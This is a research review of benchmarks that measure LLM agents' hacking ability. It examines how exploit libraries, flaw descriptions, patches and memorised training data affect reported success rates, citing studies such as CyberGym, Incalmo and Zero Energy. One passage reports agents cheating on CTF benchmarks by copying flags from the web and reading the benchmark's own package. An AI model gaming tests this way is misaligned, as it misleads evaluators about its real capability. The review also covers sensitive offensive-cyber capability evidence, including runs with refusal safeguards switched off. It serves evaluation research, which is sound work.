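Some of the larger differences in the literature come from systems whose tools include working exploits, which would remain if only the documents were removed. Mai and colleagues measured how much packaged exploits from GitHub helped their agent, TermiAgent. It attacked 230 machines, each with one published flaw and up to seven harmless services running beside it. A machine counted as a success if any of five attempts gained control of its command line. With the open model Qwen3-30B, removing the packaged exploits cut the successes from 118 machines (51%) to 83 (36%).

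The 83 do not measure what the model could do unaided. The ablation restricted access to the exploits packaged from GitHub, but TermiAgent also has more than a thousand exploits from Metasploit, and Mai and colleagues do not say they removed those.

Public exploits existed for all 30 flaws in the benchmark, so coverage could have been nearly complete, but a stored exploit does not always work. When the researchers picked one repository for each flaw, packaged it and tried it by hand, 19 of the 30 succeeded. Such failures lower S_match in the coverage formula. The agent also has to keep track of what it has found. Disabling the part of TermiAgent that selects relevant memories eliminated 79 of the 118 successes, far more than removing the exploits did.

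With the packaged exploits available, model size mattered surprisingly little. Qwen3-4B, which can run on an ordinary gaming graphics card, got into 137 machines, and GPT-5 got into 91. With VulnBot, a framework without such a collection of exploits, Qwen3-4B got into one. The smallest model that Mai and colleagues tried, with 1.7 billion parameters, still got into 67 machines with TermiAgent. Qwen3-4B's higher count doesn't show that it is a better hacker than GPT-5, because choosing a packaged exploit and following its manual is much easier than writing one, and how well a model fits the framework can matter more than its general ability.

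PentestGPT v2 shows that the value of added tools and knowledge depends on the type of target. Deng and colleagues started with GPT-5.2 and a plain command line, then added a layer with 38 security tools, stored skills and a searchable knowledge base. Completion rose from 54% to 68% on all 104 XBOW challenges. On 13 practice machines, the number fully compromised rose from eight to nine. On a simulated company network of five machines, the agent compromised two both with and without the layer. Better planning and memory later raised that to four.

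The 14 points on XBOW include more than the effect of attack knowledge. The same layer also checks the model's commands for errors and standardizes each tool's output, and the ablation does not separate these functions. In an earlier test that comes closer to isolating knowledge, the same group gave the original PentestGPT the documentation and usage instructions it lacked, and its completion rate on XBOW rose from 27% to 38%. Those instructions explained how to use tools and contained no solutions, so general material can help even where no stored exploit matches.

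A knowledge base doesn't help when neither it nor the model covers the subject. The only one of the 13 practice machines that PentestGPT v2 failed on used a custom game protocol with no public documentation. The agent recognised the service, tried three times to probe it without success and gave up. In a live competition in 2025, it completed all eight of the new Easy and Medium machines, two of the three Hard ones and neither of the two rated Insane. Deng and colleagues see the same limit in those three failures.

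The largest gap is in *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), where the Incalmo system succeeded on 37 of 40 networks and the next-best system succeeded on three. The next-best system was a command line with a prompt that an expert had helped to write. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4 and had five attempts at each network. Capturing one valuable machine or set of data counted as success. The networks were simulated, with 22 to 50 machines each, known flaws and no defenders.

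In Incalmo's standard form, the model chooses an action, such as scanning a network or moving to a particular machine, and ordinary software works out the commands. To move to a new machine, that software searches Incalmo's own library or Metasploit for an exploit that matches a known flaw, then runs it. When the model used a plain command line instead, it had to write exploits itself. In one case, it tried to write one for a well-known flaw in Apache Struts, a toolkit for web applications, but the exploit was incorrect.

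Still, the exploit library does not explain the whole gap of 34 networks. Singer and colleagues tested a version in which ten models chose from 19 ready-made low-level actions, including an exploit for Apache Struts. None of the models succeeded in any of ten networks. Caldera, an older attack tool with more than 1,000 stored actions and no language model, also made little progress. Between 47% and 90% of the commands from the plain command-line system were irrelevant to the goal, a problem that more exploits would not have fixed.

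A small follow-up supports the same conclusion. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote its own commands to break into each new machine and ordinary software did the other four jobs, the system still succeeded in all three networks tested. When the model did all five jobs, it succeeded in none. Incalmo's advantage seems to come from a combination of stored exploits, reliable execution and a good record of the network. The 37-to-3 result that Markovic cites therefore compares whole systems, including the stored exploits.

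### Do newer models change the picture?

The models in these ablations date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. Peng and colleagues tried some newer models in two of their frameworks, leaving the knowledge bases in place. Claude Opus 4.6 raised XBow-Competition's score from 77 to 99 and CTFSOLVER's from 88 to 106, gains several times larger than any from the knowledge bases. But GPT-5.2 lowered the scores to 55 and 74. This was partly because XBow-Competition treats any turn without a tool call as the end of the job, and GPT-5.2 sometimes stopped to summarise after about 20 of its 100 permitted rounds.

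Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also exploited the published Apache flaw more reliably than DeepSeek did. The flaw dates from 2021, so they may have remembered more about it, or they may have been better at working out the attack. Peng and colleagues argue that a regularly updated collection will remain useful in either case, because new flaws keep appearing after a model's training ends. They did not repeat the knowledge-base ablation with the stronger models, which would have tested this most directly.

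Deng and colleagues expect retrieved tool documentation to help less as models learn more about security tools in training. They cite five frameworks that scored 27% to 39% on XBOW with GPT-4o and 40% to 49% with GPT-5. The spread fell only from 12 to 9 percentage points, and the frameworks differ in much besides their documentation. Their own tool layer still added 14 points with GPT-5.2, so the benefit had not faded by then.

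Some evidence from later models is about written methods rather than stored exploits. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on five new web applications with a total of 118 known flaws. The models found 4–8% of the flaws alone and 10–19% with tools for controlling a browser and inspecting web traffic. Agents given a detailed testing procedure for each family of flaws detected more than 50% of the flaws in each family.

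That comparison probably overstates the benefit, because it sets a rate per family against a share of all 118 flaws. Dahiya and colleagues also develop specialised security models, which their paper argues for. Even so, matching known exploits would not easily explain a large improvement on new applications, because nobody had published exploits for those applications.

A stronger model should narrow the gap between covered and uncovered targets because it is better at working out an attack for itself and may remember a published exploit that a weaker model had to look up. It may also discard a bad match more quickly, which would reduce the harm Peng and colleagues saw. The gap is likely to last longest for flaws disclosed after the model's training ended, because the model cannot remember exploits for them. Without a stored PoC, an agent has to work out the exploit from the patch, the advisory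 or the software itself.

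## Tests that tell the model the flaw and tests that leave it to find one

Even an agent with no knowledge base can get a lot of help from the test's instructions. In 2024, GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of published flaws when it had their descriptions and 7% when it did not. Test designers can reveal more or less than a description, and what a success means depends on how much they reveal.

| What the agent gets | In the library's case | A success shows that it can | A success does not show that it can |
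|---|---|---|---|
| A working exploit | The PoC for version 2.3 | Choose, adapt and run someone else's exploit | Write an exploit |
| A description of the flaw | The advisory about the faulty login check | Turn a description into an attack | Notice the flaw without being told |
| The class of flaw | A hint that the login can be bypassed | Locate and exploit a flaw of a known kind | Work out what kind of flaw to look for |
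| The target only | The address of a server running version 2.3 | Find some way in | Find a flaw that nobody has published |
| Current software with no planted flaw | The newest version, fully patched | Find a way in that the testers did not prepare | Find a new flaw, unless somebody checks that it was new |

The table covers only what the testers tell the agent. The agent can also draw on its tools, web access and training. An agent given only an address may still have Metasploit's collection of working exploits, and some of its successes would then belong in the first row.

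### What the description was worth to GPT-4

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on 15 reproduced flaws in open-source software, 14 from CVE records and one from an academic paper. GPT-4 had a browser, a terminal, web search results and a code interpreter, and it made five attempts at each flaw. Given a description of the flaw, it exploited 13 of the 15 at least once. Nine other models and two vulnerability scanners exploited none, though the scanners could not run on several of the targets. Without the description, GPT-4 exploited one.

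Counting only the best of five attempts makes GPT-4 look more reliable than it was. Only 40% of its individual attempts succeeded, even with a description of the flaw.

Fang and colleagues conclude that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it. That is plausible, but their results suggest that the description also helped GPT-4 write the exploit. Without the description, GPT-4 identified the correct flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. If finding the flaw had been the only obstacle, it should have exploited about four. Five cases is a small sample, but the explanation makes sense, because descriptions often include which part of the software is at fault and what an attacker can do with it, and both are useful when writing an exploit.

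The runs without a description also suggest how much it would help to name only the class of flaw. GPT-4 typically listed several kinds of attack, picked one and tried variations on it without going back to the others. A hint about the class would have prevented that mistake. Dahiya and colleagues gave their agents testing procedures for each family of flaws, which had a similar benefit but also explained how to test.

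GPT-4 could search the web in both conditions and may have found a published PoC for some of the flaws, so the 87% doesn't measure what it could do with a description alone. The 7% suggests that web search is of little use to an agent that doesn't know what to search for.

### Why one agent did better without the description

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on 40 critical flaws in web applications. GPT-4o was tested in three frameworks, with five attempts at each flaw. In the one-day setting, the agent received the flaw's public description. In the zero-day setting, it received only the target and a list of eight outcomes that would count as a success, such as logging in as the administrator. The highest success rate was 25% in the one-day setting and 13% in the zero-day setting.

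AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent framework, did better in the zero-day setting than in the one-day setting. Its logs show that, without a description, it sometimes found an easier flaw than the one the testers had in mind. In a payroll application, for example, the published description is of a flaw in a page that lists payroll items, but AutoGPT found a different flaw in the login form and used it to sign in as the administrator. This counted as a success because the grading software checked only for the eight outcomes. A description can therefore hold an agent back by directing it to the harder of two flaws. Each flaw counts for 2.5 percentage points, so luck may also explain part of the difference between AutoGPT's two scores.

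The name "zero-day setting" is misleading because all 40 flaws were already public. They were published between 1 May and 14 June 2024, so a model trained later may have read the descriptions, and an agent with web access might look them up. Someone who reads that an AI "exploited 13% of zero-day vulnerabilities" will probably think it used flaws that nobody knew about, which this experiment did not test.

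Some of the successes also depended on stored techniques. One of the three frameworks, T-Agent, could use the database tool sqlmap. In the zero-day setting, 68% of T-Agent's successes were database reads, and Zhu and colleagues attribute this to sqlmap. In a billing application, sqlmap found the flaw. The model then tried 12 payloads of its own, which all failed, and got the data only by going back to sqlmap.

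*CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that a later audit found problems with the benchmark's original grading, and therefore uses a corrected version. Scores on that version are not directly comparable with the original 13% and 25%.

### The same flaws with more or less information

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, a different team from the one that built CHECKMATE, made the amount of information part of the benchmark. They collected 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects and defined four levels of help:

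- Level 0 provides the source code from before the patch.
- Level 1 adds a description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words.
- Level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed when someone triggered the flaw.
- Level 3 adds the patch and the patched source code.

The agent has to produce an input that crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one. GPT-4.1 succeeded 3.5% of the time at level 0, about 9% at level 1, and considerably more often at levels 2 and 3. The level 1 descriptions are probably better than those an attacker usually gets, because Wang and colleagues based them on the developers' notes on each patch and dropped any flaw whose notes did not indicate roughly where it was and what caused it.

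The 3.5% understates how often GPT-4.1 could find flaws. An agent at level 0 can look for any flaw, but it scores only if the patch for the intended flaw also stops the crash it caused. During the main tests, agents produced 759 inputs that still crashed the patched programs. After checking these against the latest versions and removing duplicates, the team was left with nine previously unreported flaws. It then ran agents on the current versions of 431 projects and confirmed another 25. These 34 flaws are zero-days in the ordinary sense, but none of them counted toward the agents' benchmark scores.

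Scores at level 1 have risen quickly. In the original paper, GPT-5 had the best score, 22% on a sample of 300 flaws. An online summary of Anthropic's results, also titled *CyberGym*, lists 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview, with one attempt per flaw. Mythos Preview was given a description of each flaw, so the 83% does not measure its ability to find flaws by itself. Level 1 also has little room left to measure improvement. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to their maximum scores.

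*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to the whole process of finding, triggering and repairing a flaw. In the easier setting, the agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and only has to write a patch. In the end-to-end setting, it gets the source code and has to find a flaw, trigger it and patch it. The table shows the success rates on 920 flaws, with a limit of 90 minutes per flaw. All rows except the last also had a $10 limit.

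| Model | Patched a flaw it was shown | Found and patched some flaw | Also fixed the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

GPT-5.4's end-to-end score of 65.9% for any flaw is more relevant to whether old code is safe from the agent, because an attacker will usually accept any way in. A claim that the agent can find a particular flaw should use its 22.2% score instead. Neither score measures how many of the flaws were new, because an old version of a program may contain many flaws that people have since reported. Removing the cost limit raised Opus 4.6's rate of finding and patching some flaw by about 25 points, so a low score without help may only mean that the agent ran out of budget.

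The paper is not entirely clear about what the agents saw. Shi and colleagues write that the end-to-end setting withholds all information about the flaw, but in the typical successful runs they describe, the agent begins by searching "the vulnerability description" for keywords. If some agents did have descriptions, their results would belong in the second row of the table at the start of this section.

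These benchmarks also stop at a crash, but an attacker usually wants control of the machine. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) describe exploitation as a series of steps from running one faulty line of code to taking over the target, and they criticise tests that count a crash as the end. *ExploitGym* (2026) starts from the crash. The agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and has to develop it into a working exploit. The 898 cases come from ordinary programs, Google's V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Success is good evidence that the agent can write exploits but no evidence that it can find flaws, because somebody has already found the flaw in each case.

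The newest models still have room to improve on some of these tests. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. OpenAI also tested it on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, where it scored 39.0%. The two ExploitBench scores alone can't show whether the model remembered some of the older flaws, the recent ones were harder to exploit, or both.

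### An address and an exploit library

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, argue that most tests give the agent too much information. They gave 19 models only the network address of each target. Every target had one service with a published flaw and either one or three services without known flaws, so the agent first had to work out which service to attack. It succeeded if it gained control of the server's command line. Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%.

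The study covered 300 servers but only 30 flaws. Each flaw appeared on ten servers, with different harmless services beside it. A model that can exploit a given flaw will probably do so on most of its ten servers, so the results are less precise than results from 300 independent targets would be. The repetition is useful for testing whether the extra services distract the agent.

The agents also had Metasploit, which Luo and colleagues list among their general-purpose tools. As they say, the model had no prior knowledge of the target, but Metasploit gave it a large library of exploits, and all 30 flaws had CVE IDs. A model could succeed by identifying the service, choosing the matching Metasploit module and filling in the address. The 69.3% therefore shows that the best agent could get from an address to a break-in with ordinary hacking tools. It doesn't show how often the model found a flaw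 or wrote an exploit itself. The strongest models failed mainly because the tools were inadequate or the models misused them, which is consistent with heavy reliance on tools.

Luo and colleagues single out CVE-Bench for giving agents too much guidance. The criticism is fair, because CVE-Bench's instructions name the exact address and sometimes explain how to use the application. But Luo and colleagues seem to misunderstand one of their main examples, an instruction to upload files to a certain address, which they describe as a hint about the exploit. That address belongs to CVE-Bench's grading software. The agent must first steal the files, then send them there to prove that it has them.

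### Targets with no planted way in

In all the tests described so far, apart from CyberGym's search of current software, the testers knew of at least one flaw in each target. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, has a suite called FrontierCyber that uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws and gives the agent only an objective. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers tests Irregular carried out with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group.

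Irregular explains that an agent can succeed by using either a new flaw or a known one in a realistic configuration, so the 86 successes are not a count of new flaws. GPT-6 Astra found several new flaws, including one in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server. Another was in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, which normally confines malicious code. With the sandbox on, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it.

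The UK government's AI Security Institute took a similar approach with a whole network. Its earlier simulation, The Last Ones, had a route planted for the agent to find, while its newer one, Zero Energy, has no planted route and stronger security. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. There were 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The median cost of a successful run was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

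This is much stronger evidence that models can find a way in than a success on The Last Ones. Nobody had designed a solution for the models to rediscover, and they had no internet access, so they could not look up advisories. The institute also saw them form and test hypotheses and build their own tools, which it had not seen before in its simulations. The models could still draw on what they remembered from training, and even an unplanned route can include a published flaw.

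Other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such requests. The network had automated defences but no staff to watch for intruders and respond to them. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended, so although the models had no passwords, in effect they started with a foothold in the network. The results therefore measure the ability to move through a company's network more than the ability to get into it from outside, and the institute plans to test the two separately.

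All 23 successful runs were also on one network, which is smaller than most companies' networks and has no cloud systems or real users. The runs show that the two models can break into this network very reliably, but measuring how often they succeed in general would require tests on other networks.

A model can reach the highest cyber risk level in OpenAI's safety framework by devising and carrying out novel attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The institute considers its results evidence that the models meet this criterion. A test that supplied the exploit or described the flaw could not have provided that evidence.

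### Real attackers have exploit libraries

Every test that withholds help is open to the objection that real attackers have exploit libraries, read advisories and study patches, so an agent tested without these things will look less dangerous than it is. There is good evidence that attackers have such help, including Google's "exploit_agent" and the Chinese hackers' plug-in for Claude. CyberGym includes the patch at level 3 because attackers routinely use patches to work out how to attack unpatched systems.

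The objection holds for known flaws. To decide how urgently to install a patch, the library's staff need a test in which the agent has the advisory, the patch and any published PoC. But exploit libraries have no entries for flaws that nobody has found, so an agent's score when using one of these libraries is a poor guide to the danger to fully patched systems.

Even the order in which two agents rank can depend on the condition. Suppose that agent A gets into 80% of targets when it has a matching exploit and 10% when no exploit exists, while agent B gets into 60% and 40%. If a share *u* of an organisation's systems have known, unpatched flaws, the expected success rates are

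A: 80*u* + 10(1 − *u*)
B: 60*u* + 40(1 − *u*).

In a badly maintained organisation where *u* is 90%, A gets into 73% of systems and B into 58%. In a well-maintained one where *u* is 10%, A gets into 17% and B into 42%. A and B are equally dangerous when *u* is 60%. Someone who ran only the test with exploits would always rank A as the greater threat, and someone who ran only the test without them would always rank B higher.

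Testers should therefore run both conditions on the same model and framework. *AgentXploit* (2026), a benchmark of 72 flaws in software for AI agents, includes this comparison. In one mode, testers give the agent a description of the flaw and the goal of the attack. In the end-to-end mode, they withhold the identifier, the description, the affected function and any discussion of the patch. A large gap between the two scores means the agent's main difficulty is finding flaws, while low scores in both mean it struggles to exploit them even with help. Yu and colleagues' injected identifiers serve a similar purpose, but they add the help partway through a run.

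The objection also assumes a fairly well-equipped attacker. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, compared AI agents with people on hacking tasks. It concluded that the AI available in April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely accessible, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, people with AI assistance had generally struggled, and almost none had solved the harder challenges. A novice who gives an agent a goal and leaves it to work alone may have no exploit library, so a test without one can be the realistic test for that attacker.

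A test that leaves the model to find a flaw needs a flaw the model doesn't already know. If the model read the advisory in training, leaving it out of the prompt makes much less difference than the testers intend. Live competitions and disguised targets can reduce this problem, and tests on current software avoid it when the flaw is new.

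## Measuring what the model remembers from training

Outsiders usually cannot search a model's training data, so researchers have to infer from the model's behaviour whether it remembers a flaw. Contamination means that the training data included test tasks or their solutions. *AgentXploit* does not claim to be free of contamination, because its developers could not find out what data the hosted model they used was trained on.

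A model's memory of a target can be more or less specific. In the library's case, the model might remember any of these:

- The answer: the hidden string in a practice copy of the booking application.
- The flaw: the mistake in version 2.3, from the advisory or a write-up.
- The product: how the application organises its pages and accounts.
- The kind of flaw: the usual mistakes in login checks.

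An agent that remembers the answer or the specific flaw has not discovered anything, even if it breaks in. Knowing the product or the kind of flaw is ordinary expertise, which would also help the agent exploit a flaw nobody has described.

### Flaws from before and after the cutoff

If remembering particular flaws contributes much to a model's success, its success rate should drop for flaws disclosed after its training data cutoff. Wang and colleagues used CyberGym to compare success rates on flaws disclosed before and after the cutoff, giving the agents a description of each flaw.

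| Model | Success before cutoff | Success after cutoff | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | 0.77 |

Only GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse on the later flaws. Its p-value of 0.13 means that a gap at least this large would turn up about 13% of the time even if the date made no difference. Without descriptions, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 5 of the 142 later flaws (3.5%), the same rate as on the whole benchmark.

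Failing to find a significant difference is only weak evidence that there is none. GPT-4.1's success rate on the older flaws was under 10%, and the 95% confidence interval for its drop runs from about zero to eight percentage points. The results are consistent with anything from memory having no effect to memory accounting for most of GPT-4.1's successes on the older flaws.

*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) has the same difficulty with a smaller sample. Its agent received the patch for a Linux kernel flaw and had to write a PoC that triggered the flaw. Many of the 100 flaws had public write-ups with exploit code, so remembering the write-ups would have helped. With one model setting, the agent succeeded on 48.3% of the 58 flaws from before the cutoff and 45.2% of the 42 from after it. With a stronger setting, the rates were 58.6% and 52.4%. The researchers also checked that both groups had similar shares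 of flaws that depend on precise timing, which are much harder to trigger.

The drop of 6.2 points with the stronger setting has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −14 to +26 points. At success rates near 50%, an experiment needs about 390 flaws on each side of the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of ten points. Luck also affects which flaws an agent solves. In an unchanged repeat of the stronger run, 11 of the original 56 successes became failures and 7 failures became successes.

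Few tests have anything like 390 recent flaws. *SEC-bench* (2025) compared 15 flaws from each side of the training cutoff, so each flaw accounted for 6.7 percentage points of the success rate. GPT-4o patched one more flaw from after the cutoff than from before it, and Claude 3 Haiku patched one fewer. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) had only three distinct flaws from after the models' cutoffs. It did not calculate a rate, which would mostly have measured how hard those three flaws were.

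The shortage of recent flaws is worst for the newest models, which are usually the ones people want to know about. More flaws accumulate after a model's release, but by the time there are hundreds, a newer model has often replaced it.

The dates can be uncertain too. Companies sometimes give only the month of a cutoff, and the kernel researchers found no first-hand date for Kimi K2.5. A cutoff also doesn't limit what an agent can look up. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test on mobile apps, therefore counts any flaw that was public before the run as one the agent might have known about.

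Smart contracts are a good source of recent flaws. They often hold money, so attackers keep exploiting them, and they run on a blockchain, where the attacks are public. In a project with Anthropic in 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together exploited 51% of them in simulation. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 56% of the contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

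Those two figures are not strictly comparable, because the one for recent contracts pools fewer models. Pooling fewer models should lower the combined rate, but the rate for recent contracts was slightly higher. Unless those contracts were much easier, memory of published attacks probably does not explain most of the successes.

### Fresh challenges

Researchers can also test agents on challenges that nobody has published yet. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered agents in five live CTF competitions in 2025. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two frameworks, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, with up to three attempts at each challenge. All the agents shared one team account, and the software forwarded only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the agents had little effect on the human competitors' rankings.

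The agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges on average. The same agents solved 14.4% of NYU CTF Bench, a collection of challenges from 2017 to 2023. Many of the old challenges have public write-ups from before the models' training cutoffs, so contamination is a plausible explanation for the higher score.

The live challenges may simply have been harder. Lee and colleagues compared the competitions using weights from CTFtime, a site that tracks such events, and found them broadly similar. But each weight applies to a whole competition and is only a rough guide to the difficulty of its challenges. The researchers call their analysis suggestive and say they cannot separate the two causes.

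The results for individual models are slightly better evidence for a difference in difficulty than for memory, but they don't settle the question either. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did 2.4 times as well on the old benchmark as in the live competitions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 2.2 times as well. A difference in difficulty would affect all three models in much the same way. Contamination could do so only if the three companies' models had learned about equally useful amounts from the old write-ups.

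A larger drop shows how misleading such comparisons can be. On EVMbench, a smart contract test, the best agent exploited 72.2% of a selected set of flaws. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tried five agents on 22 real attacks that happened after all the models were released, and none of the 110 attempts produced a working exploit.

The new exploitation tasks were stricter than the old ones, and this explains the agents' zero score better than the idea that their earlier successes came from memory. The agents received no hints and had to prepare the necessary tokens and make a profit. The best rate of detecting flaws was also higher on the new attacks (65%) than on the old benchmark (47.5%). It should have been lower if the agents had mainly been remembering old audit reports. The models date from February 2026 or earlier, so the zero score is also a poor guide to what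 current models can do.

The cleanest version of the method uses targets with no known flaw. Xiao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently deployed contracts, and both models found two unreported flaws. Four days after the agents found one of them, a real attacker independently exploited it. The models had no published exploit to remember, but both flaws were familiar kinds of mistake; one was a missing check on who could collect fees. The test does not settle whether finding a familiar kind of mistake in a new place counts as a discovery.

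### Looking up the answer, or being told not to remember it

An old challenge can also inflate a score without contamination, because an agent may find the solution online during the test. When Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, its success rate on NYU CTF Bench across three models rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, an increase of 62 solved challenges.

The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat. In 63, the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in 8 it used a write-up. In one case it installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from it. Several attempts can involve the same challenge, so the counts do not match up exactly, but cheating was common enough to explain most or all of the improvement. This cheating relies on supplied knowledge, and blocking internet access would prevent it.

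The researchers then tried to suppress remembered knowledge with a prompt. They told D-CIPHER not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" and to rely only on its own reasoning. GPT-4.1 went from 26 solved challenges to 17 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 23 to 18, so the total fell from 49 of 360 to 35. Treating the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

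√(0.136 × 0.864 / 360 + 0.097 × 0.903 / 360) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. The drop of 3.9 points is about 1.6 standard errors, which is not strong evidence of any effect. Both versions attempted the same challenges, so comparing them challenge by challenge would probably be more precise.

Even a larger drop would be hard to interpret. A model cannot erase what it has learned just because a prompt tells it to. Taken literally, the instruction also forbids everything the model knows about hacking, so a model that follows it might avoid standard techniques it would need for a new challenge. The experiment is too weak to support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that a significant portion of D-CIPHER's success probably came from contamination.

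### Asking for the answer without the task

A more direct test is to withhold the material needed to solve the challenge and ask for the answer anyway. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, did this with reverse engineering challenges, in which an agent recovers a flag by working out what a compiled program does. They gave models only the descriptions of 27 challenges from picoCTF, a student competition, and 61 from NYU CTF Bench, without the programs or any tools.

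Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for two of the 27 picoCTF challenges (7.4%). Flags are usually too long and unusual to guess in full, so this is strong evidence that the model had seen those two answers. No model produced an exact flag on NYU CTF Bench.

Benkraouda and colleagues also counted partial matches, in which at least four consecutive characters were correct. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 each had a partial match on 25.9% of the picoCTF challenges, and the coding model Codex on 18.5%. The highest rate on NYU CTF Bench was 3.3%. Partial matches are weaker evidence, because a flag is often a phrase related to the challenge and a model might guess one of its words.

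A model that cannot recite a challenge's flag may still remember the challenge. People who read a write-up are more likely to remember the trick than the exact flag, and the same may be true of models. The trick is also more useful than the flag to an agent that has access to the program.

Other researchers have adapted the test to tasks without flags. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) gave three models only the file names of standard test cases and asked whether each case contained a flaw. The models were right between 49.8% and 51.6% of the time, about as often as by guessing. They had evidently not memorised the answers by file name, but they might still have recognised the code. The researchers also searched 15,636 records of agents' runs for phrases such as "I've seen this before" and found none. This is weaker evidence, because a model can use a memory without mentioning it.

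*VEX-Bench* (2026) asks models to continue the text of the public discussions used to build the test. A close match would show that the discussion was in the model's training data, but not that the answer was. The benchmark's builders read the discussions behind all 75 cases and found that only three considered whether the flaw was exploitable and none contained the benchmark's answer. A model could therefore have memorized every discussion and still need to work out the answers.

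### Changing the name or the wording

If an agent relies on recognising a challenge, changing the challenge's name or description should make it harder to solve. Benkraouda and colleagues took the challenges each model had already solved, changed either the name or the description by hand, and ran the agent again. The program itself stayed the same. The table shows the share of challenges the agent still solved.

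| Model | picoCTF, renamed | picoCTF, reworded | NYU, renamed | NYU, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| Codex | 95% | 95% | 81% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 95% | 70% | 75% |

The changes had more effect on NYU CTF Bench, where the models had reproduced almost nothing from memory, than on picoCTF, where Opus 4.7 had reproduced whole flags. The two tests therefore give different answers about which benchmark is more affected by memorisation. One likely reason is that picoCTF is easier, so an agent can solve a challenge even when it no longer recognises it.

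Chance may also account for much of the drop. The researchers selected only challenges that each model had solved, so each model started at 100% and its score could not rise. Each agent had only one attempt at each altered challenge, and some successes would have become failures even if nothing had changed. In the repeated kernel experiment, this happened to 11 of 56 successes (20%). Codex's loss on the renamed NYU challenges was about the same, although the tasks were very different. Running the unaltered challenges a second time would have shown how much of the loss was due to chance.

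GPT-5's 30% drop is harder to dismiss, but memory may not explain all of it. The name of a CTF challenge often hints at the technique, so removing the name can make the challenge harder even for someone who has never seen it.

### Hiding which product it is

Real software contains many clues to its identity, including its name, version, page addresses and error messages. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, built AnonVul, a benchmark of 132 published flaws with these clues removed. The flaws are in business logic, meaning that an application fails to enforce its own rules about who may do what. In the library's case, an ordinary member might be able to cancel a librarian's booking.

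One of the flaws, in the log-management program Graylog, lets a user with few privileges obtain an administrator's access token. The researchers renamed Graylog "operations-console", rewrote an address that identified it and disguised 13 other details. For each flaw in the benchmark, they checked that a reference exploit still worked on the disguised program and failed on the patched version. Agents cannot read a disguised program's name, but they might still recognise the program by a detail the researchers missed.

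To measure how much the clues matter, Yang and colleagues put the product names and versions back for 20 of the flaws. Six agents tried each flaw once with the source code and once without, making 240 attempts with the product hidden and 240 with it visible. They found the flaw in 51 attempts (21.25%) when the product was hidden and 98 (40.83%) when it was visible.

The net gain of 47 is the 64 attempts that changed from failure to success minus the 17 that changed from success to failure. If the names made no difference, the 81 changes should split about evenly. A split of 64 to 17 would then be very unlikely if the attempts were independent.

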